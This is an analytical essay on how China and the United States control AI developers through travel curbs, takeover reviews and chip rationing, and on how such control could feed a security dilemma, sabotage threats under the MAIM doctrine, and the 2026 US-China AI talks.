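In 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. By May 2026 they required some founders, researchers and executives at private companies to get approval before any trip abroad. Beijing had long restricted nuclear scientists and managers of state companies in this way, but rarely the staff of private firms. Officials chose people partly for their importance to the country, regardless of rank, according to *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint. In September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to another Bloomberg report, relayed by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

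New rules that took effect on September 15 let China stop citizens from leaving if they break technology trade rules and endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned that outsiders will only learn how officials use this power from actual cases. The travel approvals for AI staff began months before the rules took effect, so published law doesn't fully show what officials do.

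The government has also blocked the sale of an AI startup to a foreign company. Manus, which builds an AI agent on top of Western models, closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. In March 2026, Chinese authorities barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal, announcing the decision in one line (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*).

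The Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that China's block on Meta's takeover of Manus was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in the country's AI sector under investment rules from 2021. Those rules let officials review a purchase in three stages over up to 105 business days, or longer in special cases. Officials can consider where a company's technology, staff and data came from, not just its legal address. Zhou suggests that they wanted to keep all three out of American hands, but the one-line order did not give this as a reason.

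In all these cases, officials blocked the movement of people, data, chips or a company. None resembles the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on military use. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese developers have been deeply involved in the country's military industry, although such work would probably be secret. The Chinese military may have little need to compel them, since many of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

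### Chinese and American powers compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Developers give early access voluntarily, but the government has threatened export controls | Developers need a license for domestic services, and the regulator can withdraw a product |
| Chips | The government can order priority deliveries for defense and restrict exports | The government approves purchases of foreign chips and influences where companies put them |
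| Staff | Researchers can usually resign and travel freely | Some researchers need approval to go abroad |
| Sale to a foreign buyer | A government committee reviews deals that may affect national security | The planning agency reviews such deals, even if the company has moved abroad |
| Resisting an order | Developers can sue and criticize the government publicly | The internet regulator can act without a court, and public resistance is risky |

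China and the United States have similar powers over foreign takeovers, and Zhou compares their reviews. The two countries differ most in how a developer can resist the government. Anthropic won in one court, lost in another and argued its case in public throughout. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not comment publicly when Chinese regulators questioned them.

The Cairo Review expects the American and Chinese systems to fail in different ways. American officials may leave developers alone until a crisis and then improvise, as they did with Fable 5. Chinese officials may gradually add so many controls that the best researchers leave and the companies stop experimenting.

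### Obedience and performance

The second danger is what The Cairo Review calls a "paradox of control". Beijing can more easily make a company cooperate than Washington can, but it cannot order one to innovate. Leading Chinese developers depend on ambitious young engineers, commercial customers, open research and fierce competition with one another. Chinese policy documents promise better pay, easier movement between jobs and support for private firms, which suggests that officials recognise this dependence.

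Travel limits make it harder for researchers to take valuable knowledge to American companies. But ThePrint warns that the limits could also hurt recruitment, because an engineer who wants an international career may leave before becoming important enough to restrict. Those most likely to leave are young, so the loss might not show in Chinese models for years.

Chinese models are now only months behind the leading American ones, which is good evidence that a state can supervise its developers closely without ruining them, at least while they remain private and compete. Beijing has not openly seized a developer or forced one to retrain a model, so China's experience provides little evidence that either would work.

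Copying makes the performance of Chinese models harder to interpret. According to Stan's account of Anthropic's report, the seven developers conducted roughly 190 million exchanges with Claude, and Alibaba accounted for about four-fifths of them. DeepSeek's campaign involved more than 12 million exchanges in 14 days. If these allegations are right, part of the Chinese developers' success depended on copying an American company. A state that took over the leading developer would have no more advanced developer to copy.

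The remaining gap does not prove that state control holds China back either, because Chinese developers are also short of chips. Some of the shortage comes from Beijing's rationing, but much of it comes from American export controls. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported in November that new American rules would probably slow Chinese AI development further, and that Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays.

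The delay to DeepSeek's model is the clearest case of official guidance slowing a developer. But such guidance may now cause less delay. According to Duffy, another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had trained its advanced GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips by early 2026. A policy that slows developers for a year or two could still make China less dependent on foreign suppliers later.

### How control in one country can spread to another

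Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe. Compelling AI developers could produce one in five steps:

1. The United States forces a developer to serve its military, perhaps only because it fears losing access to a model it already uses.
2. Chinese officials see the order but cannot be sure of the motive, so they prepare for the possibility that Washington is mobilizing its AI industry for war.
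3. They tighten control over Chinese developers and direct more of their work toward the military.
4. American officials take this as proof that Chinese developers were always part of the state, and demand more from their own.
5. Each government now has more reason to fear falling behind, and less reason to believe the other's assurances.

Some evidence suggests that the misreadings in steps 2 and 4 do occur. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of the company's engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. American analysts often describe Chinese developers as effectively nationalized. Both views are hard to correct because they are partly right.

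The evidence for step 3 is much weaker. China tightened its travel rules in the months after the Pentagon's ultimatum, but people who described the rules to reporters said they were meant to stop technology leaks. Beijing blocked the Manus sale to keep Meta from acquiring the company, a motive that has little to do with the Pentagon's powers over Anthropic. Both measures are responses to competition with the United States, but nobody has shown that either is a response to American compulsion of developers.

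A stronger reaction could still come later. The Cairo Review lists five conditions that might lead Beijing to take harder measures. Perhaps the most important is evidence that American developers have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's. It also lists four triggers for Washington, including a Chinese breakthrough. An advance in either country could therefore push both governments toward more control.

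### The threat of sabotage

A rival that fears losing the race may also try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, might bomb the data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that this threat already exists.

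A contract that lets soldiers use an existing model would be very unlikely to provoke such an attack, but a national project that pooled the country's best researchers and chips might, because it would look much more like a bid for dominance. The project's secrecy would also leave rivals guessing how close it was to success, and a government that guessed wrong might attack too early.

The threat can deter only if a rival is able to detect the project, judge its progress and damage it seriously. The leading state must also believe that the rival would risk war. These conditions are hard to meet, particularly if developers can spread training across many sites or make progress through better methods that satellites cannot detect. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a commentary cited by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), set out changes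 the doctrine would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence.

Threatening to attack a rival's data centers could be dangerous even if the threat doesn't deter the rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. If each side also expected the other to attack its data centers, it would have another reason to strike first.

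### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that could lead the United States to race for superintelligence also give it reasons not to. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a state about to lose the race faces a threat to its survival and may go to war to avoid losing. Katzke and Futerman also think a race would make people more likely to lose control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy. Someone could reject the argument about war by rejecting the first assumption, but would then lack the main reason to race.

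They also disagree with people who see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Some invented scores show the difference. Suppose each government values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
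| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back scores 4p on average and racing scores 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if p is more than two-thirds. If an American takeover of AI developers lowered China's estimate of p from 75 percent to 60 percent, China would switch to racing, although it would still prefer that both sides held back.

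The result depends on the score for racing alone. If that score were 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice at every value of p, and the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a high score, because he thinks a clear American lead would leave time to make AI safe. Katzke and Futerman would choose a low one, because they think the winner might lose control of what it built or be attacked before finishing.

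### Whether a rival would mobilize anyway

Supporters of a national effort can reply that American restraint would not stop China. Beijing was steering DeepSeek toward Huawei's chips in 2025, well before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, and it has its own reasons for wanting to control powerful companies. Aschenbrenner expects an all-out Chinese effort once the country's leaders take superintelligence seriously. He doubts that a treaty to halt development would last, because a small lead could quickly become decisive and both sides would be tempted to break it. He would rather the United States build a secure lead first and then offer China a deal.

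China began steering its developers early, which supports the first part of this reply by showing that Beijing does not need American provocation to direct them. But rationing chips and restricting travel fall far short of an all-out military effort, and American actions could still affect how quickly China moves to one.

Even if China will mobilize no matter what the United States does, the United States still has to choose a response. It could protect model weights better, build more data centers or buy from several developers. Those measures would help in a race and look less threatening than a takeover.

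Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from a secure lead also has a timing problem. If China believes the lead will soon be decisive, it has the most reason to attack just before the United States is ready to offer a deal. Offering a deal earlier would be safer, but the United States would have less leverage.

### The talks of September and November 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could ease the security dilemma by letting either government ask the other about a suspicious event before reacting to it.

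Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

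If Bessent's account is accurate, Trump accepted from Xi a principle close to one of the limits his administration had rejected from Anthropic. Officials could fairly answer that an elected president may accept a limit for the whole country, but a company may not impose one. Still, the agreement would weaken the claim that the United States must keep every lawful military use open to stay ahead of China.

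The results match The Cairo Review's forecast that the talks would do more to manage crises than to control weapons. Its reasons were that Washington fears giving away technology and Beijing fears that safety rules are a way to contain China. It suggested a narrow agenda that included testing for dangerous capabilities, giving notice before releasing high-risk models, protecting model weights and reporting incidents.

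### State control and an enforceable agreement

A government can keep an international promise about AI only if it can make its own developers comply. If the United States agreed to notify China before an American company released a model with dangerous cyber abilities, it would need to know about the model and be able to delay the release. Mandatory reporting and a clear power over releases would make such an agreement easier to enforce. The current American arrangement, which relies on voluntary access and occasional letters from the Commerce Department, is a poor basis for such an agreement.

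Government ownership would add little to that power and could make the agreement harder to verify. Customers, investors and former employees all reveal something about a private developer's work, whereas a military project would be classified and its managers would have strong reasons to keep foreign inspectors out.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit weapons even though their governments owned them. But each side could count many of the other's missiles from space, while a data center running a forbidden training run may look the same from outside as one serving ordinary customers. Inspectors would probably have to monitor chips or examine records inside the building. A government that had taken over its developers to win a race would find it much harder to grant that access.
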